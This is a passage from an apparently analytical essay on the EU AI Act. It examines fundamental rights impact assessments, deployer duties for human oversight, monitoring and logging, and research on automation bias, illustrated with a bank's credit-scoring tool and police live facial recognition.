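Most of this concerns context. The question about the period of use is also one of the few places where the Act mentions duration, but the bank can answer it completely with "from January 2028, with no end date".

#### Who has to do one

The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Recital 96 lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice among the areas where private organisations may provide public services, so a private hospital or university may well be covered.

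Article 27 does not require private companies that use AI to recruit or dismiss staff to do an assessment unless they provide public services, although recruitment is on the Annex III list and losing a job can do more harm than being refused a loan. Systems used in critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, are exempt. All Annex I systems are exempt too, because the article applies only to systems that are high-risk through Annex III. A public hospital therefore has to assess software that sorts emergency patients, but not its surgical robot.

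*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the consumer organisation CECU, criticises this limited scope and the duty's "minimal procedural safeguards", and calls for the people affected to take an active part. Recital 96 says only that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, where appropriate. The bank may therefore describe the risks to recent immigrants without consulting any of them.

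#### Whether it changes anything

Article 27 requires the bank to identify risks and say what it will do if they materialise, that is, after someone has been harmed. It does not require the bank to change how, where or on whom it uses the tool, and it sets no level of risk above which the bank must not go ahead. A provider, by contrast, has to reduce risks until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable.

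The bank must send its results to the market surveillance authority, but it does not need the authority's approval, and Article 27 does not require the authority to read them. EU data protection law is stricter. If a data protection impact assessment shows that a high risk would remain, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. A bank that scores people will often have to do that assessment too, so the pressure to change its plans may come from data protection law.

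The assessment applies to the first use. In similar cases the bank can rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider, which saves work but is risky if the setting differs. The bank also has to update the information when it "considers" that something has changed. If its applicants gradually become younger and nobody at the bank notices, the bank arguably has no duty to update the old assessment.

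The assessment can still be useful, because the bank has to write down which groups the tool may harm before it scores anyone. If the bank records that recent immigrants are likely to receive wrong scores and uses the tool anyway without addressing the problem, the document will be evidence against it in a later discrimination claim. A sensible bank would rather fix the problem or send those applications to a person. But this incentive works only on organisations that complete the assessment honestly, and one that looks less carefully for harms will have fewer to explain.

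Lack of skill may be a bigger obstacle than dishonesty. FRA found that many of those who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically.

#### The official template

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire to help deployers with the fundamental rights impact assessment. The AI Office, the Commission's department for the Act, developed it with input from FRA. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), and a draft explanatory notice covers the rules, including who has to do an assessment and when. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems and asked them to express interest by 4 December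 2026.

Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and the Commission plans a version they can fill in online. Until then, they can use unofficial aids such as *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which ECNL wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, mainly for public authorities.

The Digital Omnibus changed little in Article 27 and left the list of what an assessment must contain as it was. In the older wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment had to "complement" any data protection impact assessment that already met part of the duty. Now the deployer may refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them in, and the template has to allow this where relevant. This should save the bank some duplicate paperwork, but it also makes it easier to fill an assessment with passages written for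 another purpose, such as keeping data secure.

### The context rows of the grid

With these duties entered, the rows for control by context look like this:

| Kind of control | Phase | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty | What the overseer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control by context** | Design | Use data suited to the intended setting (Article 10(4)) | None | Nothing specified |
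| | Deployment | State the intended purpose and the circumstances that may lead to risks (Article 13) | Follow the instructions (Article 26(1)); some deployers: assess the impact on fundamental rights (Article 27); police: have the time, place and persons authorised for live facial recognition (Article 5) | Nothing specified |
| | Use | Analyse performance data, including interaction with other AI systems where relevant (Article 72) | Keep input data relevant and representative, where controlled (Article 26(4)); some deployers: update the assessment (Article 27); police: tie each retrospective search to a specific offence (Article 26(10)) | Decide not to use the system in a particular situation (Article 14) |

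Some of the duties in the table apply only to some deployers. Without them, the bank's column would contain the instructions and the input data, both of which refer back to a purpose that the provider defined. The overseer's ability in the last row limits on whom the system is used, but only for one applicant at a time and only if the overseer notices a problem.

The police entries in the grid are the strongest, and they depend on a judge, who is outside the grid and has no interest in selling or using the system. Nobody comparable reviews the setting where the bank's tool will be used before it produces its first score.

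### How EU law writes operating conditions for driverless vehicles

EU law is more specific about context for vehicles. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, uses the concept of an **operational design domain**, meaning the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. These can include weather, time of day, road type and geographical area. For example, a driverless shuttle's domain might be twelve mapped streets in daylight, without snow.

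The manufacturer defines the domain, much as the provider of an AI system defines the intended purpose. Under the vehicle rules, however, the vehicle itself must detect when it is about to leave its domain or when a condition no longer holds, and respond, if necessary by stopping safely. An approval authority assesses whether the vehicle can do this before the manufacturer may put it on the market. A shuttle that kept driving through a snowstorm would fail, even if its manual said "not for use in snow".

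The AI Act does not set these rules. Vehicle approval law is listed in the part of Annex I that covers products subject to only a few of the Act's articles, so most of the high-risk duties described here do not apply to a driverless shuttle.

A credit-scoring tool could have an operational design domain too. It might cover salaried applicants between 21 and 67 who live in Germany and want to borrow up to €50,000, as long as national unemployment stays below 8%. The tool would not score anyone outside those limits, and it would alert the bank if the mix of applicants moved too far from the test data. Most of this needs only ordinary software. The checks built into the tool would be control by design, enforcing a decision about context that the company and the bank had already made.

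The comparison works less well for conditions that no sensor or form records. A vehicle can measure rain, but a scoring tool has no data showing that an applicant's employer is about to close. Social conditions also change without a clear boundary. Until a tool has been through a recession, nobody knows whether it becomes unreliable at 8% unemployment or at 11%, so any unemployment limit would be partly a guess. The limit would still be useful, because someone would have to review the tool when unemployment reached it. No article of the Act explicitly requires a provider to write its operating conditions in this form.

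### Whether a civilian deployer can control its surroundings

The Act has a good reason for its lighter approach, which is that many deployers cannot choose whom they serve. An army can choose to use a weapon in an empty stretch of sea, but a benefits office has to serve everyone entitled to benefits, and a hospital cannot turn patients away because they differ from those in the training data. Exclusion can also harm the people it is meant to protect. People kept out of an area where a weapon is used are usually safer for it, but a bank that excluded every unusual applicant to protect them would be denying them loans. A general duty to restrict whom a system is used on would therefore be impossible for many deployers to meet, and harmful in some cases.

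A legal argument also supports the defence. Deployers have to follow the instructions for use, so a limit on context that the provider writes there binds every deployer, and the Act does not need a separate article for each of the eight areas in Annex III. Data protection law, the Charter of Fundamental Rights and national rules add further limits.

This argument is more persuasive about limiting whom a deployer serves than about limiting where it uses a system. A deployer can do the second without the first, as long as it has staff to do the work without the system. The bank can send any applicant for whom the tool is unsuitable to a loan officer. The hospital can switch off the sepsis model on a ward where it performs badly and still treat every patient. But staff cost money, and the deployer may have bought the system to save on them.

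The strength of the legal argument depends on how specific the instructions are. If they limit use to "salaried applicants in Germany, for loans of up to €50,000", an authority can check whether the bank stays within that limit, and the bank can be fined for ignoring it. But if the stated purpose is just "consumer lending", the bank can score almost anyone and still be following the instructions. The provider must support such a broad purpose with suitable data, but for a credit-scoring tool the provider also checks those data itself.

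Neither argument explains why the Act requires so little of deployers that do control the setting in which they use a system. A private employer decides which vacancies to use screening software for, in which countries and for how long, and it can stop using the software between recruitment rounds. Unless it provides public services, it does not even have to record those choices in an impact assessment.

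## Control in use: what the deployer must do while the system runs

While a high-risk system is running, Article 26 of the AI Act requires the deployer to monitor how it works, report dangers, keep its logs, sometimes suspend its use, and assign people to oversee it. A bank that is allowed to score almost anyone because the system's purpose is worded broadly depends heavily on these duties, since a loan officer may be the last person who can stop a wrong score from leading to a refused loan.

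The bank's duties begin in December 2027. Until then, companies settle by contract, if at all, whether there is a real human fallback, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and human oversight.

### Assigning overseers and supporting them

Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority. At the bank, this means loan officers who understand credit, have learned how the tool works and are allowed to depart from its score. The bank must also give them the "necessary support".

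Deployers often have little evidence of this. Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, draws on readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations, where teams tended to offer an organisational chart as evidence. Sharma would rather see a named reviewer, a list of what that person may decide, a trigger for intervening, a route for escalating problems and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. The sample is small and comes from one consultant's clients, but the finding is plausible.

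"Support" is the hardest of the four requirements to define, and it may matter most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that services loans and whose reviewer handles 300 proposals a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that is 96 seconds per proposal. The reviewer approved the agent's proposals to freeze customers' accounts, and the company remained answerable for those decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the approvals as evidence that the oversight design had failed, and borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for such a reviewer, who absorbs the blame for a failure without having had the authority or information to prevent it.

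Our bank could easily have the same problem. Suppose it receives 4,000 applications a month and assigns one loan officer to watch the scores for half of each working week, or about 75 hours a month. The officer has 68 seconds per application. If a proper check takes three minutes, the bank needs 200 hours a month, which is more than one full-time job.

Article 26 sets no maximum caseload. The Commission's forthcoming guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers could suitably include one, or at least a method for calculating it. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists these guidelines among the Commission's plans for 2026, but they do not seem to have appeared yet.

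### Monitoring, and a special rule for banks

The overseers watch individual scores, but the bank itself also has to monitor the tool. Article 26(5), as published by the European Commission, requires this "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions include a monthly comparison of refusal rates by age group, the bank has to carry it out.

However, many banks will never apply this rule directly, because a financial institution subject to EU rules on internal governance counts as meeting the monitoring obligation if it complies with those rules. This is presumably meant to spare banks two sets of controls on the same activity. But financial governance rules are largely about whether a bank is well run and can bear its losses. A bank's risk managers will look for a tool that approves too many bad borrowers, because that threatens the bank, but they may not notice one that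 wrongly refuses good borrowers, because the bank never sees the profit it loses.

It is less clear whether the special rule also covers the duties to report and to suspend. They are in the same subparagraph as the duty to monitor, so a bank could argue that it does. I think the narrower reading is better, because the text mentions only "the monitoring obligation" and a bank's internal governance does nothing to warn the software company or the authority. The special rule does not change Article 26(2), so the bank must still assign and support its overseers.

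### When the deployer must stop

Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to consider that using it according to its instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the market surveillance authority and either the provider or the distributor without undue delay.

Suppose the bank follows the instructions exactly and finds that the tool gives unjustifiably low scores to applicants who have recently changed their surname, most of them women. It has to stop using the tool and report the problem. Overriding those scores one by one would not be enough, because the fault is in the tool and other banks probably use it too.

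The duty to suspend covers risks from use "in accordance with the instructions", so if the bank had skipped a review that the instructions required, it could say that its own mistake caused the danger and that the duty did not apply. It would be admitting a breach of Article 26(1) and would have to correct its practice, but the clause would not clearly oblige it to tell the authority. The separate duty to report serious incidents partly closes this gap, because it applies however the deployer used the system. The deployer must immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so proven discrimination should count.

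Both duties depend on someone noticing a problem. A bank that never compares its refusal rates for men and women has no obvious "reason to consider" that anything is wrong, although a court might hold that the bank's own files gave it that reason and it failed to look.

Article 26 also doesn't explain how a suspension ends or who does the work in the meantime. If the bank suspends the tool, it still has 4,000 applications to assess that month. If it has dismissed the staff who used to assess them by hand, it must suspend lending too, and the head of lending will want very strong evidence before agreeing. When Sharma asks organisations for their suspension threshold, "the room often goes quiet".

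### What the logs can prove

Under Article 26(6), the deployer must keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Financial institutions must keep them with the documentation that financial law already requires. If the software company runs the tool on its own servers, the bank may not control some of the logs.

The Act requires deployers to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months. For lending, that period should be longer than the minimum, because a borrower who was a bad risk may take a year or more to default. By then, a bank that had kept its logs for only six months could no longer check what its officer saw.

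*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy the logging duty and yet fail to support a finding that effective oversight was possible. A line such as "application 2217, score 540, accepted, 14:02" shows that someone clicked, but an investigator would also need to know what information the officer had on screen, whether the officer could still change the outcome, and how the click related to the refusal. Even a bare log has some uses. If it records the time of each click, for example, it can show that an officer accepted 60 scores in five minutes.

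With these duties, the remaining rows of the grid are as follows:

| Kind of control | Phase | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty | What the overseer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control in use** | Deployment | Identify oversight measures for the deployer and describe them in the instructions (Articles 13 and 14) | Assign and support overseers (Article 26(2)); implement the measures in the instructions (Article 26(1)) | Act with the necessary competence, training and authority |
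| | Use | Analyse performance data, including what deployers report (Article 72) | Monitor, report and, where there is a risk, suspend (Article 26(5)); keep logs (Article 26(6)) | Notice faults, interpret outputs, override them and stop the system (Article 14) |

### Arranging oversight or achieving it

The last column of the grid lists abilities, which a person can have without using. Suppose the bank's officers see 48,000 scores in a year, of which one in 200 is wrong, and override none. They have let 240 wrong scores through, even though they had training, authority and a working override button. Has the bank broken the law?

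On Gardhouse and colleagues' reading of Article 26, the bank only has to arrange oversight, and it has done so. They point out that paragraph 2 only requires the deployer to assign competent people, and that the monitoring duty only requires it to observe passively and suspend use if a risk arises. They add that the provider must specify oversight measures but the deployer need not implement them.

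Their last point probably goes too far, because the bank has to follow the instructions, including any oversight measures in them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also treats oversight as something the deployer must implement. But if the instructions require a second review, the second officer can still approve all 240 wrong scores, so the bank can arrange oversight as instructed without achieving it.

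A more demanding reading relies on the word "necessary" in Article 26(2). Support must be necessary for something, most obviously the effective oversight that Article 14 is meant to make possible. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the test in Article 14 is whether a person was effective as an overseer, whereas under the wording of EU data protection law the test is only whether a person was present in the decision. On this reading, if the bank's officers miss every error for a year, they evidently lacked some necessary competence, authority or support, and the bank is responsible for that.

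But Article 14 is addressed to the provider. Baum and colleagues take its effectiveness requirement seriously, yet they derive design obligations for the provider from it and place the organisational work under Article 26. A court could use Article 14 to interpret the word "necessary" in Article 26, but it could hardly fine a bank under Article 26 for every error an overseer missed.

The wording best fits something in between, like the duty of a doctor, who must treat a patient competently but need not guarantee a cure. The bank would have to create conditions in which its officers could reasonably be expected to catch wrong scores. One missed error would not show that the bank had failed to do so, but a year of missed errors at 68 seconds per application would be strong evidence that it had.

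On any of these readings, Article 26 does not explicitly require the bank to show that its officers override scores when they should. The bank need not count overrides, plant false scores as a test or estimate how many errors its officers miss. An authority that suspected rubber-stamping would have to ask for the logs and gather the evidence itself. A refused applicant who sued would find this even harder. The EU had planned an AI Liability Directive to address problems of evidence in such lawsuits, but the Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports no successor.

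Counting overrides would not show whether oversight is working either. Baum and Laux note that a large part of good oversight is watching attentively and rightly leaving the system alone. Zero overrides may mean that the tool is excellent or that the overseer is absent, and the only way to tell is to check some of the scores independently.

### What the weapons framework asks for

The weapons framework is firmer on this point. Boulanin and colleagues require the user to exercise judgement and intent in specific attacks, not merely to be able to. The ICRC (2022) similarly calls for limits on how long, how widely and on what scale an autonomous weapon may operate, to "enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack".

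ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from a committee of researchers who campaign for arms control of robots, describe an ideal in which a commander is fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack, can react to any changes since the planning, and takes an active mental part in the attack. ICRAC contrasts this with accepting whatever is in front of you as the whole truth. For example, a man firing a rifle may look like a hostile target, when a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

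A loan officer can make the same mistake. An applicant who missed three payments may look unreliable until the officer reads the letter explaining that the applicant was in hospital at the time. Article 14 requires the tool to let the officer disregard its score, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires the officer to read the letter.

Holding the bank to the military standard for every score would be unfair, since even in war nobody has to approve each shot, and refusing a loan is easier to undo than killing someone. But the framework's warning about rubber-stamping applies to a loan officer who approves every score.

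### Deciding and overseeing are different jobs

The phrase "human in the loop" causes some of the confusion because people use it both for someone who takes part in a decision and for someone who supervises it. Baum and Laux distinguish these roles by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

If a lending tool cannot refuse a loan until an officer signs, the officer is part of the decision process. If the tool refuses loans by itself unless an officer steps in, the officer is outside the process but can correct it. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for people in this second position who are also prepared and able to reduce the system's risks substantially. An officer who clicks "approve" on every refusal is in the loop but does not oversee the system.

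EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank may think that adding a person's signature avoids the restriction. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder to argue in *SCHUFA*, which held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

The same officer may both decide cases and judge the tool, and in a small branch there may be nobody else. Baum and Laux regard this as a design problem. The officer who decides knows the cases but has lost some of the distance needed to judge the tool, and may have got used to thinking in its terms. They suggest having someone independent review the overall pattern, or having the software flag where an officer's decisions diverge from an independent benchmark.

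Overseers can also act at different times. An officer who can stop a refusal before the letter goes out protects that applicant, while an analyst who reviews last month's refusals can only protect later applicants. For AI agents, it may be better for the deployer to set limits in advance, and Baum and colleagues think that setting them could be part of the deployer's duty under Article 26. Correcting an agent's actions afterwards is often not possible. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that rolling a system back requires a safe state to return to, and an agent that has already sent the money may have left no such state.

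### From Green's critique to newer experiments

While the Act was still a proposal, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argued that it should require tests of human oversight. The piece cited a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in the United States in 2018. According to the piece, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to stop paying attention, and it alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision.

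In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) recount Ben Green's general argument, made in 2022, against policies that rely on human oversight of government algorithms. Green objected that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, without evidence that they can. Worse, he argued, the policies let agencies justify adopting flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

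Wilson and colleagues summarise a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI working together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Where the AI was better than the people, adding people made the results worse, and where it was not, the combination did better. This is a problem for the Act's reliance on human oversight, since a bank will presumably buy a tool because it outperforms its staff. But the review compared overall performance, and an overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they catch the errors that do people the most harm.

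#### The Commission's own experiment

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a Joint Research Centre test of oversight by people who make such decisions for a living. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play the part of applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up numbers, as a stand-in for work, and then decided how much of a loan to pay back in a game with real money. The researchers used the results to train "generic" AI models, which took gender and nationality into account, and "fair" ones, which did not.

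In the summer of 2023, each of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI and 477 had advice from a generic one, which favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

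Yet even weak influence changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which presented the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

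I find the warning the most telling part. Article 14 requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, and here the researchers had told professionals in plain words what was wrong with the AI. It still shifted their choices. (Being warned about a biased tool is not quite the same as being warned about one's own trust in tools, so the parallel is imperfect.)

The stakes were small, at around €4 to €6 per person, and the decisions concerned a game about adding numbers, not mortgages. The participants made the decisions, but nobody was assigned to look at the pattern across them. Anyone who had added up the choices of those 477 people could have seen that they favoured men. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on each decision-maker to correct a biased tool, but weaker evidence against oversight by someone who sees the totals.

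#### When the candidates look equal

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment that suggests more obedience to AI. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, and names or memberships signalled their race. Participants first chose without AI, and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions from a simulated AI. Their choices mirrored the AI's bias. One of the researchers' remedies reduced the bias by 13%.

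The task may explain why this result differs from the European one. When candidates are equally qualified, participants have little basis for rejecting the AI's suggestion, whereas the European professionals saw applicants who differed in income, education and interview score. Applicants close to a bank's cut-off, the ones for whom a loan officer's review is supposed to matter, are more like the equally qualified candidates.

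Automation bias is therefore only one of the ways oversight can fail. Overseers may accept bad advice, reject good advice, or do both. Yet Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions. They worry that providers could respond by designing systems that push overseers to distrust outputs too much. The bank would then pay for needless corrections, and some applicants would lose loans that the tool had rightly approved.

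### What effective oversight needs, and who can supply it

Recent theory tries to explain these failures by the conditions under which they occur. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They measure oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so even a perfectly staffed oversight team is ineffective if it does neither.

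They also distinguish three levels of ambition. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next level, a person detects errors and decides whether to override them. The most demanding is synergy, where people correct the wrong outputs and trust the right ones, so that person and system together may perform better than either alone. The Act does not specify which level it requires, and the research suggests that synergy is rare in decision tasks.

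For monitoring and intervention to succeed, Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions. Applied to the bank, they divide up roughly like this:

| Precondition | What it means in the loan office | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is available | The officer can see which data produced the score | Provider, with the bank's own records |
| The overseer can detect the warning signs | A missing income figure stands out, and the officer has time to see it | Provider for the screen, bank for the time |
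| The overseer interprets them correctly | The officer has learned from past cases what a wrong score looks like | Bank, with the provider's explanations |
| The overseer is able to act | The officer has the skill, the authority and the willingness to depart from the score | Bank |
| Intervention is feasible | Somebody has the hours to assess the application by hand | Bank, if the provider has built an override |

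The bank appears in every row. Laux and Ruschemeier reach a similar conclusion from the psychology of automation bias. The causes of this bias include tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, accountability and the social environment, and a provider controls few of them. Yet the Act makes the provider alone responsible for enabling awareness of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will do no more than display a notice, and argue that Article 14 should require measures that make the bias less likely. They also want the technical standards to refer to current research and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.

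These accounts agree partly because Kevin Baum and Johann Laux worked on several of them, including the framework by Gaube and colleagues. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework as a template in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They showed that the template helps people think through their arrangements, but have not yet shown that following it prevents harm.

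In the hiring case, two people were formally responsible for oversight, and each could rely on the other. The same problem could arise at the bank, so having a second loan officer review every narrow refusal may add less than it seems to, unless the bank decides what the second officer is checking for and withholds the first officer's opinion.

#### Time and incentives

Time is the easiest factor for the deployer to measure among those it controls. Incentives are probably the easiest to get wrong, and Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. They also note that people are bad at watching passively for long periods, so even an officer with plenty of time will miss things by the end of the afternoon.

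Even without automation bias, a loan officer has good reason to leave the system's refusals in place. If the officer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the officer's name is on the file. When a wrong refusal stands, the applicant goes away and nobody at the bank learns of the mistake.

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed a small group of 13 professionals, who said they put their company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

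A bank could do much about that without waiting for the EU to act. It could write down when an officer should depart from a score, give officers a fixed number of applications per shift, and stop counting speed in their appraisals. It could also approve a small random sample of applicants whom the tool would have refused, and tell the officers how those loans turned out. The bank would lose money on some of those loans. Article 26 does not explicitly require any of this, and a competitor that gives its officers 68 seconds per application will have lower costs.

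## Two worked examples: live facial recognition and screening of job applicants

An auditor can also apply the completed grid to systems other than the bank's. The examples here are police live facial recognition and software that screens job applicants for a private employer. For each system, the auditor lists the harms, enters in each cell any measure and the party who must take it, marks the cells that stay empty, and checks whether another kind of control makes up for them.

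### Live facial recognition: harms and grid

Suppose police in an EU city put cameras on a shopping street to look for suspects in a series of armed robberies. National law allows this, and a judge has authorised it. The software compares every passing face with the photographs on a watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score exceeds the match threshold, it alerts nearby officers.

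This can harm people in several ways:

- Officers may stop the wrong person. In February 2024 the system used by London's Metropolitan Police matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. The judges Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, recount that officers doubted the match, yet questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints.
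- The system may miss a suspect, who walks on.
- It scans everyone who passes, and some people may stay away from a protest or a place of worship because of that.
- Errors may affect some groups more than others.

| Kind of control | Phase | Provider (software company) | Deployer (police) | Overseer (officer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control by design** | Design | Test accuracy before sale | Empty | Empty |
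| | Deployment | State the tested accuracy | Set the threshold as instructed | Empty |
| | Use | Keep accuracy consistent | Empty | Empty |
| **Control by context** | Design | Use data suited to busy streets | Empty | Empty |
| | Deployment | State the intended purpose and known risks | Have place, hours and persons authorised; assess the impact on rights; use only a registered system | Empty |
| | Use | Analyse performance data | Stay within the authorisation; keep watchlist photographs relevant | Decide not to use the system in a given situation |
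| **Control in use** | Design | Build a screen for comparing faces and a way to stop the system | Empty | Understand what an alert means |
| | Deployment | Describe how to verify a match | Assign and support trained officers | Have the authority to dismiss an alert |
| | Use | Analyse reported problems | Monitor, keep logs, suspend if there is a risk | Dismiss wrong alerts; stop the system |

Under Article 26(8), in the European Commission's published text, a public authority must not use a high-risk system that it finds is not registered in the EU database.

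Most of the empty cells are harmless, but the important gap is in the rows for control by design. No article sets a match threshold or a maximum rate of false alerts, so both depend on what the provider tested and wrote down.

### Changing one control at a time

The following figures come from the United Kingdom, where the AI Act does not apply, so they cannot show what EU law requires of the police.

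The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, used street video from 2022 for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). In the video, 401 recruits, mostly from acting agencies, walked through real crowds. The laboratory ran the software against 180,000 police photographs and scaled the results down to smaller watchlists. At a threshold of 55 and with a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, the laboratory expects one false alert for every 5,700 people not on the watchlist.

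On the busiest day of filming, an estimated 38,000 people passed the cameras on London's Oxford Street in eight hours. At a rate of one false alert per 5,700 people, that gives 6.7 false alerts. In the table, one control changes at a time and the others stay the same.

| Control changed | Kind | New setting | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Threshold 55, 18,000 photographs, 8 hours, Oxford Street | 6.7 |
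| Threshold | Design | 45 | 46 |
| Threshold | Design | 60 | 1.9 |
| Watchlist | Context | 1,800 photographs | 0.7 |
| Hours | Context | 2 hours | 1.7 |
| Place | Context | Queen Street, Cardiff | 2.2 |
| Officer verification | Use | Officers dismiss one false alert in three | 6.7, leading to 4.4 stops |

Raising the threshold from 55 to 60 removes about 70% of the false alerts. In this test, the share of watchlisted people whom the software recognises falls only from 89% to 87%.

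Shortening the watchlist helps because each photograph on it is another chance of a wrong match. An EU judge would probably never authorise a search for 18,000 people under Article 5. If the order named 18 robbery suspects, the same scaling would give one false alert in about 150 such days, though this extends the method far beyond what the laboratory did. A shorter list would not have helped Thompson much, since brothers are likely to look alike.

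The hours and the place matter in proportion to the size of the crowd. (The Cardiff figure extrapolates from 7,000 people in four and a half hours to about 12,400 in eight.) Limits on hours and place are also the only controls in the table that reduce the number of people scanned. A two-hour limit cuts that number from 38,000 to about 9,500, whereas a higher threshold or a shorter watchlist leaves it unchanged.

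The place also affects how far officers should trust an alert. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a page by a group that campaigns against the technology, reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false. The rate of false alerts per face was very low, but the share of alerts that were false was 100%. For the Metropolitan Police, that share was only 2.1% in roughly the first eight months of 2024, according to Holgate and Farbey. An officer should be much more doubtful of an alert in a place where hardly anyone on the watchlist walks past.

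The laboratory did not test officer verification, so the last row of the table relies on London's experience. Holgate and Farbey report 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025, four of which led to no contact between the police and the person. Officers may not have recognised all four as wrong, because they may have lost someone in the crowd. The AI Act requires two people to verify each match, unless EU or national law considers that disproportionate for policing. If a second officer independently dismissed another third of the false alerts, the number of stops would fall from 4.4 to 3.0, but two officers looking at the same pair of faces will often make the same mistake.

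### How far to trust these numbers

The estimate of 6.7 false alerts for Oxford Street is imprecise because the laboratory recorded only seven false alerts in about 4,000 walks past the cameras at a threshold of 55. Chance alone could put the true figure between about 3 and 14, and the uncertainty is larger still because all seven alerts came from three people.

Results on the street can be better or worse. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, or about one in 300,000. In the preceding months, the rate was one in 33,435. The force had meanwhile raised its threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 (on the scale of a different product, made by NEC), which probably explains part of the improvement. It had also changed its policy on watchlists and locations.

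Detection was much worse on the street than in the laboratory's test. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes a University of Cambridge experiment in which paid actors walked past Essex Police cameras. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist, compared with 89% in the laboratory's test.

Crowds also make detection harder, especially for shorter people. In an earlier test of the NEC software, reported in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), the software recognised 91% of people taller than 170 cm on the most crowded day but only 77% of shorter people, probably because others hid them from the camera. A judge who authorises a search for a missing child at a station during rush hour may therefore be authorising it where the system is least likely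 to find the child.

Averages also hide differences in false alerts between groups. At a threshold of 50 and with 18,000 photographs, the National Physical Laboratory expects one false alert per 1,900 people overall, but one per 375 Black women. UK police guidance suggests staying below one in 1,000, which the system does overall but not for Black women. At 55, there were too few false alerts to show whether the difference persisted. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the Metropolitan Police's figures were Black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, which is fair but also a reason to keep collecting data.

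### What makes up for what

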